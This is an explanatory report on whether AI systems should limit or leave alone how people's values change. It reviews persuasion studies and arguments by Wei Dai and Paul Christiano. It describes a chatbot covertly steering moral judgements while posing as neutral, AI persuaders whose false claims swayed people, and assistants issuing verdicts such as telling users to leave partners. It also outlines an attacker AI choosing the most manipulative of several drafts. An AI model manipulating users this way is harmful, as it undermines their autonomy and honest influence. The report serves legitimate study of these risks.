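# Limiting people's value change through oversight, or leaving it to extended reflection

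## What would it mean to oversee how a person's values change?

People's values change over a lifetime. Children adopt their families' loyalties and later drop some of them, some adults convert to a religion, and new parents often care less about their old priorities. Relatives, schools, churches and advertisers have always influenced these changes. An AI system that talks with the same person every day for years is a newer influence. Should it be designed to keep the person's value change within limits, or to let the person reflect and then accept whatever values result?

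Marta, an invented example, is a pacifist at twenty-six. She thinks killing is wrong even in defence of others, she has turned down a well-paid job because the firm made missile parts, and most of her friends come from the peace group she joined at university. At thirty-six she works in procurement for a defence ministry and thinks that people who refuse to fight for their neighbours are shirking. Her views changed gradually. During those ten years she saw a war on the news, married a man whose brother was in the army, moved to another city and read a good deal. She also talked most evenings with an AI assistant that remembered their earlier conversations. In the third or fourth year, the assistant could have reminded her of what she used to say about killing, or suggested that she wait before letting the old friendships lapse. It could have prevented the change through its choice of what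 to show her, or it could have sped the change up.

One answer is that the assistant should have kept the change within bounds. A bound is a limit on how far, how fast or by what means a person's values may change before an overseer acts. An overseer is any AI system or institution that can monitor someone's value change and limit it. On this view, the younger Marta had a claim on the assistant, and she would have wanted it to guard against ten years of small steps that nobody remarked on. The other answer is that the assistant should have protected her room to think, with honest information and enough time, and then accepted her as she is at thirty-six. The fullest version of this answer is extended reflection, a long period in which a person or a society examines and revises its values before acting irrevocably on them.

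In AI research, "oversight" usually means people supervising AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the idea that AI should simply satisfy preferences, uses "scalable oversight" in that sense, to mean people checking the work of systems whose output has become hard to check. In this report, "oversight" means an AI system watching over a person.

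### Values, preferences and beliefs

There are hundreds of guidelines for AI, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) points out that they too often describe values so vaguely that developers have to decide what they mean. An overseer could not work from such vague descriptions, because it would not know which changes to react to.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. Marta's nonviolence was a value if she would have kept to it even when people would die as a result. A belief is a view of how things are, for instance that armies deter invasion. A preference, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it, is mathematically just an ordering of two options. It can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. The ordering leaves out the person's reasons. They propose modelling a decision in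 three stages: the person evaluates the options under each value separately, weighs the results against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing yields no ranking, for example when someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom.

Value change is change in what a person cares about for its own sake, not in her beliefs about how to get it. We cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. In Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of approximately rational choice, the probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is how much the person values each outcome, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what she believes may happen, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option.

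Suppose rearmament is worth $+1$ to Marta if it prevents a war and $-1$ if it provokes one, and staying out is worth $0$. In one history, her probability that it prevents a war rises from 30% to 70%, so its expected value rises from $-0.4$ to $+0.4$. In another, her probability was 70% all along, but she used to subtract $0.8$ for taking part in preparations to kill and has stopped doing so, which also raises the value from $-0.4$ to $+0.4$. With $\beta = 2$, the chance that she backs rearmament rises from 31% to 69% in both histories. Her values change only in the second, but nobody could tell the two apart from a record of her votes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also fault the model for leaving out people's systematic errors, which would add a third explanation, that she has not changed at all and is judging badly.

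An overseer would therefore need to know her reasons as well as her choices. An assistant that hears her think aloud every evening has far better access to those reasons than someone who sees only what she buys or how she votes.

### How preferences change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list five routes by which preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. In adaptation, which they take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, a person's wants shrink or grow to fit what is available. A girl whose village has no secondary school may stop wanting one. Drift happens without anyone directing it. A young doctor whose colleagues all talk about private fees may find after five years that she cares more about money than she did, without having decided to. It is value drift when the change affects what a person cares about for its own sake and she neither chose nor endorsed it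 along the way.

Learning includes facts about oneself as well as the world. Someone who starts a vegetable garden to save money may discover that she likes gardening for its own sake. Reflection means examining what one already thinks. A man who loves his dog but eats pork may ask himself what the difference is and come to care about pigs. Volition means changing one's values deliberately, and the paper's own example is practising an art form to appreciate it better.

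When a person's values change through learning or reflection, a system can partly address the problem by aiming at informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more or had thought harder, and treating the change as a correction. This doesn't work for drift, volition, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the resulting preferences are no better informed than the old ones. The girl who has stopped wanting school, for example, has learned nothing new about school. A system that served whatever she wants now would accept a preference that came from harm, and optimising for current preferences may also shift them. Marta's ten years probably include some of all five kinds of change, and the assistant would have had to tell them apart as they happened.

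### Evidence that values are malleable

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that human values change, starting with examples from childhood. A child who loves animals and wants to be a vet may come to care about the arts and want to be a violinist instead. Children also have no stance on many of the things adults hold values about, from marriage to anarchism. One could object that the adult values were already latent in the child, but Ammann counts a change as genuine if it could have gone another way. A child who cannot bear violence may become a pacifist, or may come to think that only a state with a monopoly of force keeps violence down, and the early aversion does not determine which.

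That last example is weaker than it looks, because the two adults may care about the same thing and disagree about what brings it about, which would be a difference of belief. Her argument from open-endedness is stronger. People have limited minds and start without a complete picture of the world, so they keep meeting situations they have no stance on. Reliable contraception was one, and artificial wombs may be another. It is hard to see how anyone could have held a latent value about something they had no way of representing.

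L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience includes more dramatic cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains her two conditions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, life goals and how she moves through the world. Tasting durian for the first time, an example of Paul's retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, meets the first condition because the taster can't learn from other people's reports what the fruit is like or how she will value it. Parenthood, Paul's central case, meets both. Love can meet both gradually. No single coffee or dinner with an acquaintance transforms a person, but after some decades she has become someone she could not have imagined at the start.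 Marta's change was gradual in the same way.

Critics dispute the epistemic half. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination can extrapolate from babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that such a person may have undergone the transformation earlier. This dispute matters little for malleability, because the personal half is enough, but it matters more for consent. If Marta at twenty-six could not know what holding the later values would be like, any permission or refusal she gave in advance was based on a guess.

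Some experiments have tested when people think a change makes someone a different person. In studies by Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2020), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people treated morality and personality as most central to who they are, consistent with earlier findings by Strohminger and Nichols. They also rated a change as more drastic when it was undesired or for the worse. An overseer that judged changes by how different the person seemed would therefore tend to intervene against changes that people dislike and overlook equally large ones that they welcome.

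In Paul's cases, the experience causes much of the change in a person's values. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, describes people who work to change their own values. Aspiration is her term for working deliberately towards a value one does not yet fully grasp. *Proleptic Reasons*, an earlier essay of hers, gives the example of an aspirant who sets out to appreciate classical music, knowing that her present appreciation is defective and wanting to improve it. Callard contrasts her with a person who joins a gym hoping to develop a taste for exercise. The gym-goer already values health and is serving that value. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and it need not produce a new value.

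Aspiration faces a dilemma, which Callard adapts from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it does not follow, the new value seems to be something that happened to her. Callard answers that the later self, not the earlier one, sets the standard by which the aspirant's present efforts succeed or fail. The aspirant understands this later self dimly at first and then better. Callard limits this claim to norms, so it does not require the future to cause anything in the past. Parents and teachers help the aspirant but cannot do the work for her. Callard's model case, in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, is a liberal arts degree.

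Some philosophers accept that people set out to acquire values and doubt only that explaining this requires a new kind of reason. Even if they are right, people's values are still malleable, and overseeing the change is still difficult because someone who aspires to new values moves away from her old ones on purpose and, early on, cannot fully say why.

### The case for fixed values

The opposing view is that people's terminal values, which they hold for their own sake, don't change, while their instrumental values, which serve as means, change with circumstances and information. Someone who wants the yellow box because it holds chocolates loses interest in it when she learns that the chocolates are gone, but she still likes chocolate. Perhaps the person who comes to love poetry has likewise found a new way to get the pleasure she always wanted.

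Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the classic statement of this position in economics in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. Mises Daily's commentary of the same title quotes their claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They offered explanations of addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which look like changes in taste, that left tastes stable. The method is powerful because it rules out "tastes changed" as an explanation, which economists could otherwise apply to any behavior without being able to predict it.

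Ammann makes the same complaint about the view that values stay fixed. Its defenders can always posit a deeper value that didn't change, and a deeper one behind that, until every apparent change in values counts as a new way of pursuing the same one. By then the fixed value is something like "pleasure" or "utility", which no longer predicts whether the person will take to poetry or jazz. A reader of her post proposed settling the dispute by polling people at various ages. Polls would record changed answers, but a defender of fixed values could attribute them all to changed beliefs, as Marta's two histories illustrate. The disagreement is partly about which description is more useful.

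Whether terminal values can change still affects what an overseer should do. If they are fixed, the overseer has a stable target. It should help Marta get her facts right and keep other people from misleading her about means, and any apparent change in what she ultimately wants is an error or an illusion. Through extended reflection she would discover the values she already has, and two honest attempts should reach the same conclusion. If terminal values are malleable, there is no such target, and someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later Marta's values count.

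It is better for an overseer to assume that people's values are malleable. Some values, such as the wish not to go hungry, may be close to hardwired, as Ammann allows. But an overseer can only act on values specific enough to show which changes a person would object to. Nonviolence is that specific, and it is the sort of value people adopt and later give up. Any underlying values that stay fixed are too general to help the assistant with Marta.

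### Judging the process and judging the result

At thirty-six, Marta will say the change was for the better, but she is judging by the values it gave her. At twenty-six, judging by her old values, she would have disagreed. Callard explains why thinking harder does not solve this problem. Suppose someone has exactly three values. She cannot test the first by asking whether it is valuable, because she already values it and will answer accordingly. She can ask whether someone who held only the other two should hold it as well, but even a clear answer would be about somebody else, since she holds all three. She can also check whether her values cohere, and may conclude that she ought to care about something she is now indifferent to, but reaching that conclusion is not the same as caring about it.

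According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by combining the values of their past, present and future selves. Each self's local value function gets a weight, and the person maximises the general value function built from them. Paul objects that this treats one's own future self as a third party and assumes that one can compare how strongly different selves care.

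The weights are also a problem. If the early Marta scores the change at $-1$ a year and the late Marta scores it at $+1$, the sign of the sum depends on how much weight each of them gets. If every year gets equal weight, an early change that cannot be undone will usually have a positive total because the person who approves of it is around for longer, so the test would approve of a successful brainwashing.

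Ammann instead concludes that we should judge a value change by how it came about. Her 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, starts from three premises: values are malleable, some cases of value change are legitimate and some are illegitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She argues that AI should therefore neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. By legitimacy she means a quality of the process, much as a voter can accept an election as fair and deplore the winner. Her provisional test is how far the person steered the change and could have stopped it. On this approach, we can judge whether something went wrong in Marta's case without first deciding whether pacifism is better than its opposite.

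Ammann accepts that judging value change by its process can rule out good results. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone on earth peaceable overnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the line between legitimate and illegitimate change is not obvious, but both answers to Marta's case need one. Someone who wants to limit the means of influence has to specify which means are forbidden, and a defender of reflection has to specify when a person has reflected and when somebody has manipulated her.

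### One person and a whole society

Everything so far concerns one person and would need changes to apply to a society. The two are connected, since part of what people value consists of their ties to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality. But a society's values can change even if no member's do, because older people die and younger ones grow up caring about other things. An overseer that kept every adult's values within bounds would not detect this change.

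Reflection also differs between a person and a society. Marta can look up her old friends from the peace group and see what she would have been like had she stayed. A society that changes as a whole has fewer such comparisons, and humanity, the subject of William MacAskill's and Toby Ord's proposal for a "long reflection", has none. Marta can also stop reflecting when she is satisfied, whereas a society needs a rule for deciding when it has finished, and people who disagree with the result will have to live with it too.

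## Do AI systems already change what people value?

A few minutes of conversation with an AI system can shift people's moral judgements, political opinions and charitable giving. It is much less clear whether such conversations change their values. Values are more stable than judgements about single cases, but researchers mostly measure the judgements because they can do that in an afternoon. Assistants that remember earlier conversations are also too new for anyone to have studied how using one for ten years affects a person.

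### Moral judgements after five minutes

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could move moral judgements in a direction the researchers set. They analysed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, after excluding one for incomplete data. Each participant saw eight short scenarios of moderately bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. For each one, they rated on nine-point scales how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four rounds they discussed the scenario with the chatbot, and in the other four, the control condition, they discussed neutral subjects such as cats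 and dogs with a second chatbot.

If someone's first rating of an act's immorality was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, and at exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. To make people stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of a role. To make them more lenient, it brought up the pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and the chance of putting things right. It was instructed to pose as a neutral coach, use questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing.

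Forty-seven people rated the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later. Only 26 of them had gone through the strict condition, since the others had given no rating low enough. These are the average immorality ratings of those 26:

| Condition | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which expresses a change relative to how much the ratings vary. For the strict condition they give 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 at the follow-up (2.07 in their abstract), and for the lenient condition 0.74 and 1.04. These values suggest a very large effect that grew over the two weeks, but there is little sign of growth in the ratings themselves, which barely moved after the first session and did not differ significantly between the second and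 third measurements. Dividing each change by the average spread of the two sets of ratings, a common way to calculate d, gives about 0.95 both times for strictness, and 0.45 and then 0.53 for leniency. These are still substantial changes for a five-minute conversation.

A bigger problem with the two-week result is regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so regression would produce the same pattern as persuasion. The control group's average stayed flat, but this does not rule out regression, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. When the researchers split the control ratings into high and low, neither half had moved just after the conversation, so the immediate shift looks real. By the follow-up,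 though, the high control ratings had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. This narrowed the gap between them, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the title suggests.

The control conversations also didn't discuss the scenario. Participants had 13 seconds for their first moral rating, so some of the later shift may have come from thinking about the case for five minutes, regardless of which view the chatbot argued for. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the scenario without trying to move participants toward a particular judgment.

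The results for punishment were weaker and less consistent. Averaged over both directions, punishment ratings at first moved slightly the chatbot's way, but this effect had disappeared by the follow-up. When the conditions were analysed separately, the strict condition raised ratings only at the follow-up, and the lenient condition never lowered them significantly. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot targeted only immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate kind of judgement. They also infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it.

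These results may not show that anyone's values changed. A participant who judges the manager less harshly after hearing about family pressure may care about fairness as much as before but see the case differently. The researchers also chose scenarios near the middle of the scale because ratings there had room to move. Marta's pacifism was a firm commitment that she had lost a job over, and we can learn little from an experiment on mild nepotism about how easily such a commitment changes. The researchers did not measure conduct, or anything after the sixteenth day.

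### Priorities on a values questionnaire

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to measuring values themselves. In this preregistered study, 200 adults went through three phases. In each phase, they read about someone who wanted advice on a dilemma, wrote advice for that person, and filled in the PVQ-RR, a standard questionnaire about personal values. The researchers centred the scores by measuring each value against the participant's own average, so that someone who agrees with everything does not appear to have stronger values.

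The groups differed only in the second phase. Three discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner. The fourth read a fixed answer that combined the output of the same three models. Because everyone received an AI's view of the dilemma, the comparison isolates the effect of conversation.

According to the paper's title, talking with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards "personal focus". The questionnaire is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, in which personal focus covers values such as achievement, pleasure and independence, as opposed to values concerned with other people and the social order. The models were there to help people think, so the shift looks like a side effect of ordinary helpfulness, whereas the Hong Kong chatbot was aimed at a particular change. If values are deeper and steadier than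 passing preferences, a temporary shift was probably closer to a change in mood or attention. Someone who has just discussed a personal problem may still have personal concerns in mind when she answers the questionnaire.

### Changed opinions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

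The AI systems moved people by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

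Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write and how fast. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

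In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for years for the charity increased giving by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's influence extends to what people do with money, at least when the sum is small.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the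 canvassers.

People can change their opinion on a policy without changing their values, because policy opinions rest partly on factual beliefs. Someone who wants fewer people to sleep rough may stop supporting rent control after an AI gives her thirty claims about its effect on housing supply, but her goal is the same. Checkable claims were important in these experiments, which suggests that much of the persuasion worked this way, by changing what people believed or how strong they thought the evidence was.

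The donations can be interpreted the same way. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Suppose a participant already cares about children in poor countries but assumes that charities waste most of what they receive. If the AI convinces her that her 40 pence will pay for something useful, she gives it. She cares about the children as much as she did before, and only her belief about the donation has changed, as in the first of Marta's two histories.

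A real change in someone's values should affect their other choices. Someone who had come to care more about distant children would probably also respond differently to other charities, or to a cut in the foreign aid budget. The change should also last even if they learn that one of the AI's claims was false. The experiments on policy and giving were not designed to test either prediction. The second donation decision comes closest to testing the first, because people who had become more generous should have given more of the new pound too, but the researchers did not detect an increase.

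One could plausibly reply that values often follow conduct. Someone who gives once may start to think of herself as generous, and after a few years of giving she may become generous. This is a reason to study people who talk with an AI repeatedly, as Hackenburg and colleagues recommend. One ten-minute conversation does not seem enough to start this process.

### Ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which users, rather than researchers, decided what the chatbot was for. Its sample was 1.5 million conversations that ordinary customers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read the sampled conversations instead of reading them themselves. A small model first discarded conversations with no apparent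 bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

One scale measured "value judgment distortion potential". A conversation has this potential when the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, so that the AI's values could override the user's. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a transcript seldom shows the user's own values. They counted distortion as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as an expression of regret.

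Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for value distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

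In a typical case, a user described a conflict with her partner and asked whether she was in the wrong. The assistant called the partner toxic or manipulative and told her to leave, without asking what she wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always sought these verdicts and rarely argued with them. An assistant can influence people this way without aiming to persuade them, because they ask for its judgement.

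The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In some of the distorted actions, users sent a partner or relative messages that the AI had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of actual distortion of value judgements. They warn that this doesn't prove it never happens, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A method that relies on regret will also tend to miss the most complete changes, because someone like Marta at thirty-six approves of her change and has nothing to regret.

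To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those with actual distortion of value judgements got a much lower share. The second result is shaky because the researchers found no confirmed examples to check their classifier for such cases against while developing it.

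In the same sample, distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The causes are unclear because the models changed, and the kinds of people who leave ratings and their willingness to confide in an AI may have changed too.

If users like having judgements made for them, developers who train on users' ratings might produce assistants that do more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry with a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies roughly as human raters would. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage taking over people's judgements.

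### The rubric for distortion and learning

People also learn about morality by talking, and a useful measure has to leave that alone. The classifier's rubric for value judgements separates the two mainly by who does the reasoning. The examples here are condensed from it:

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant asks questions or offers several views, and the user works out a position | Someone asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship, worries about seeming judgemental, and reaches her own conclusion |
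| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a verdict on a small matter | Someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying after three dates, and the assistant says yes |
| Moderate | The user keeps asking for verdicts, or the assistant gives one very confident verdict on something important | The assistant tells someone who wants to study art that the parents are right and engineering is the responsible choice |
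| Severe | The user treats the assistant's moral judgement as better than her own | Someone asks more than forty times whether she is a good person |

The classifier accounts for how often the pattern occurs, how much is at stake, how confident the assistant sounds and whether the user pushes back. Distortion does not include factual questions, educational settings, exploration in which the user joins in the reasoning, reassurance in a crisis, tactical help with a goal the user has already chosen, or agreement with a judgement the user has already made.

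On the whole this is a sensible way to recognise moral learning, because it lets a person change her mind completely as long as she does the thinking herself. But the exemption for agreement is a serious gap. Suppose Marta remarks that her old friends from the peace group seem naive, and the assistant agrees. A month later she says that refusing to fight is a luxury, and it agrees again. She makes the judgement herself each time, so each conversation would probably score "none", even if the steady agreement led her to views she would not have reached alone.

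The rubric may also be too strict with people who are trying to acquire a value. Callard's student of classical music has to trust her teacher that a piece is worth hearing before she can hear why. The exemption for educational settings covers her, but much moral learning happens outside any course, and a person who relies on a wiser friend's judgement for a while can look just like one who has given up her own. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself and say that whether it does harm depends on whether the resulting judgements fit the person's values, but a single transcript seldom shows this.

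### How far to trust machine classification

Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rating of "mild" is within one level of three of the four possible answers.

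False positives inflate a rate more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 50 conversations in every 100,000 are truly severe, and that the classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. About 100 of the 150 conversations it flags would then be mistakes. The first screening step may remove many such mistakes, but the researchers did not measure how many, and the step also discards about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. The researchers say their rates are not precise estimates. The ranking of subjects, with relationships far above software, is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

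The classifier also assessed each conversation separately, without information about what the user had thought a year earlier or what she did the next day. Claude's users may differ from people who use other assistants, and those assistants may behave differently from Claude.

### Size, duration and direction

The immediate effects are well established for opinions and moderately well established for moral judgements. They are large for such short conversations, but at least for opinions they mostly fade. About 14% of the AI's effect on policy attitudes remained after five to ten months, at least as large a share as for human persuaders.

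Whoever sets up an AI system can choose the direction of its influence. The Hong Kong chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, and the AI persuaders argued for whichever policy the researchers gave them. When nobody chooses a direction, the system may tell users what they seem to want to hear, as in the conversations about partners, or influence them in a way nobody planned, as with the shift towards personal focus. Warning people may not protect them. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the users knew about the bias beforehand.

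The main gap in the evidence is that data on single conversations don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose an assistant shifts someone's attitude by a tenth of a point a day, far too little to notice, and each shift fades at the average rate implied by the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which leaves 14% of it after ten months. If the shifts add up, the total after a year is about 14 points, as much as one session with a highly persuasive AI achieves for a short while. If hearing the same argument again has no further effect, the total stays close to a tenth of a point.

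Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. These findings don't show whether participants' values changed, because a person's values could change a good deal without her feeling any better or worse.

To learn whether an assistant changes people's values, researchers would have to assign people to use different assistants, or none, for years. People's values change anyway, so researchers could measure the assistant's effect only against a comparison group. They would have to ask participants to explain their values as well as rate them, and watch what participants do when acting on a value means giving something up, as it did for Marta when she turned down the job. Afterwards, they would have to tell participants how the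 assistant had influenced them and ask whether they still stood by the resulting values.

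## Why might people's value change need bounds?

Without long-term evidence, the case for bounds rests mainly on arguments about what could go wrong. Some support a bound on the means of change, and others a bound on its speed or content. A bound on content limits how much a person's new values may differ from the reference values, the starting point from which the overseer measures change.

### Well-meaning AI in unfamiliar conditions

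Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, compares human values to a machine-learning model. Such a model often fails on inputs unlike the examples it learned from, a problem called distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has searched for because they make it fail, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. Dai's argument runs roughly as follows:

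1. People's values formed in a narrow range of conditions and may give poor or arbitrary verdicts outside it.
2. AI systems, including ones that sincerely try to help, will take people outside that range.
3. By default, AI will speed up new technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it.
4. So helpful AI may corrupt people's values without anyone intending it.

An assistant that tries to find out what someone likes most is in effect searching through possible experiences, and a long enough search may turn up one that exploits a weakness in her preferences, such as a far more absorbing version of social media. If she sincerely asks for moral advice, the assistant might also give her a wrong argument whose flaw she cannot find. Dai suspects that many ineffective charities already work like adversarial examples, because they trigger people's sense of helping without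 helping much. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he still lists distributional shift in humans among the problems that AI researchers, policymakers and the public may need to understand better.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison is weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a situation is beyond their competence, and human reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones people evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. Dai accepts that people have this safeguard and feel confused when instinct and reasoning disagree. But instinct and reasoning can err in the same direction, especially when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and either can overrule the other. He suggests that people exploited such failures in Nazism and cults, using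 only human skill.

The first premise also raises a philosophical difficulty. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because the animal is a cat, but it is less obvious what could make someone's values wrong about a situation nobody has met before. Dai has no complete answer, but he points out that some values seem more arbitrary than others. Someone might care about fairness because of what she learned in childhood, or care about something new because a cosmic ray hit her brain. She could object to the new value without believing in moral truths, since she has no reason to let an accident decide what she cares about.

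Estimates of the risk vary widely. Dai once guessed that, given superhuman AI, the risk of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was above 20% and comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that work on the problem was about ten times less cost-effective than work on AI's motivations.

If people's moral understanding lags behind their circumstances, the natural remedy is to limit the speed of change so that they have time to catch up. There is also a case for restricting the search for influences that people find hardest to resist. But the argument gives little support for limiting which values people can adopt, because it doesn't show that people who enter unfamiliar conditions will come out with worse values.

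### Deliberate manipulation

Dai's other main worry is AI that changes people's values on purpose. If many people and companies have their own AI systems, each person or company can gain by shifting other people's values in its favour, even when the others lose more than it gains. It is also easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to defend them against manipulation. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the intended view or behaviour, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and success at that is much harder to test. So Dai expects attackers to have the advantage. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, including with friends who might be repeating what an AI told them, but they would lose much of what helps their moral thinking develop.

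The contest also favours people with simple, settled values. Someone who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, and by his own standards he loses nothing. Suppose that Marta is unsure whether her pacifism makes sense during an invasion and wants to hear good arguments on both sides. Her AI has to let arguments through, and some of them may be manipulative. If this happens widely, settled people will change the minds of uncertain people more often than the reverse, whoever is right.

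Christiano disputes the claim that defence is much harder than attack. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will sway Marta for a reason she would not endorse, an equally capable AI on her side can predict the same thing and warn her. People who want her attention could also be required to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. He thinks the problem resembles computer security, which may prove too hard for society to handle but is not especially hard in principle.

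Suppose an attacker's AI drafts five replies that a sincere person might write, then sends the one that moves Marta furthest towards militarism. If the drafts' effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, the chosen reply moves her by about 1.16 units on average. After a hundred messages she has moved about 116 units, whereas a hundred sincere messages would usually leave her within about 10 units of where she started. No single message looks odd, but a defender who knows that sincere conversation has no overall direction would soon notice the pattern.

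But sincere conversation often has a direction too, because one side has better arguments. If Marta's AI doesn't know which conclusion is right, it may not be able to tell a long manipulation from a series of good reasons. Christiano accepts that this can happen when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but Marta and her AI don't. Moral questions may often depend on such knowledge.

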